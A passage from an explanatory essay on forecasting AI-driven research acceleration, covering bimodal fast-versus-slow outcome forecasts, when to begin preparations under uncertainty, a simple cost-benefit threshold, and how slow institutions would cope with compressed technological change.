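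It also argues that technology as a whole advances at the average rate of its fields, so mathematics and computer science could progress quickly while clinical trials slowed medicine. Averaging works for counting discoveries, but if Jones is right about weak links, it works less well for measuring their effect on people's lives, because slow fields would limit what fast ones could contribute.

The paper considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, even with these obstacles. A more sceptical reader could halve that probability and still see a substantial chance of an outcome that people expecting either an explosion or a plateau tend to leave out. AI research may have a better chance of such a decade than other sciences, since its main equipment is chips and their number is already growing much faster than 34% a year.

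### Planning for two peaks

A forecast has two peaks when most of the probability is on a fast outcome and a slow one, with little in between. The growth equation tends to produce this if the number of chips is fixed, because progress speeds up on one side of r = 1 and slows down on the other. AI Futures Project found that its new model gives less probability to both very fast and very slow outcomes than its old one, partly because the new model lets the supply of computing grow. Planners should therefore check whether the two peaks remain after adding growth in the number of chips.

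If they are, planning for the date in the middle is a bad idea. In the ten-doublings example, a government that aimed to have new rules ready in ten years would be almost seven years late in the fast case and 65 years early in the slow one.

Waiting for better evidence can also take too long. After two years, software would be 5.8 times as efficient in the fast case and 3.3 times as efficient in the slow case, a difference that is probably large enough to notice. By then, only 1.3 years of the fast case would remain. Preparations that take two years therefore have to start before anyone knows which case is real, but those that take six months can start afterward.

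Suppose preparing early uses 1 unit of resources, and being unprepared for the fast case would lose 20 units. If preparing prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of the fast case is above 5%. So a planner who thinks the slow case is more likely can have good reason to prepare for the fast one. Plans that are hard to reverse are worthwhile only if the fast case is more likely than that, because they could do a lot of harm if progress turned out to be slow.

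The limited but fast outcome needs preparation too, since people and institutions would not speed up with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a version of the last century that happens ten times as fast, in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Some decisions could wait for better AI advisers, but a committee that takes a year to agree on a rule would face ten years' worth of new technology by the time it finished.
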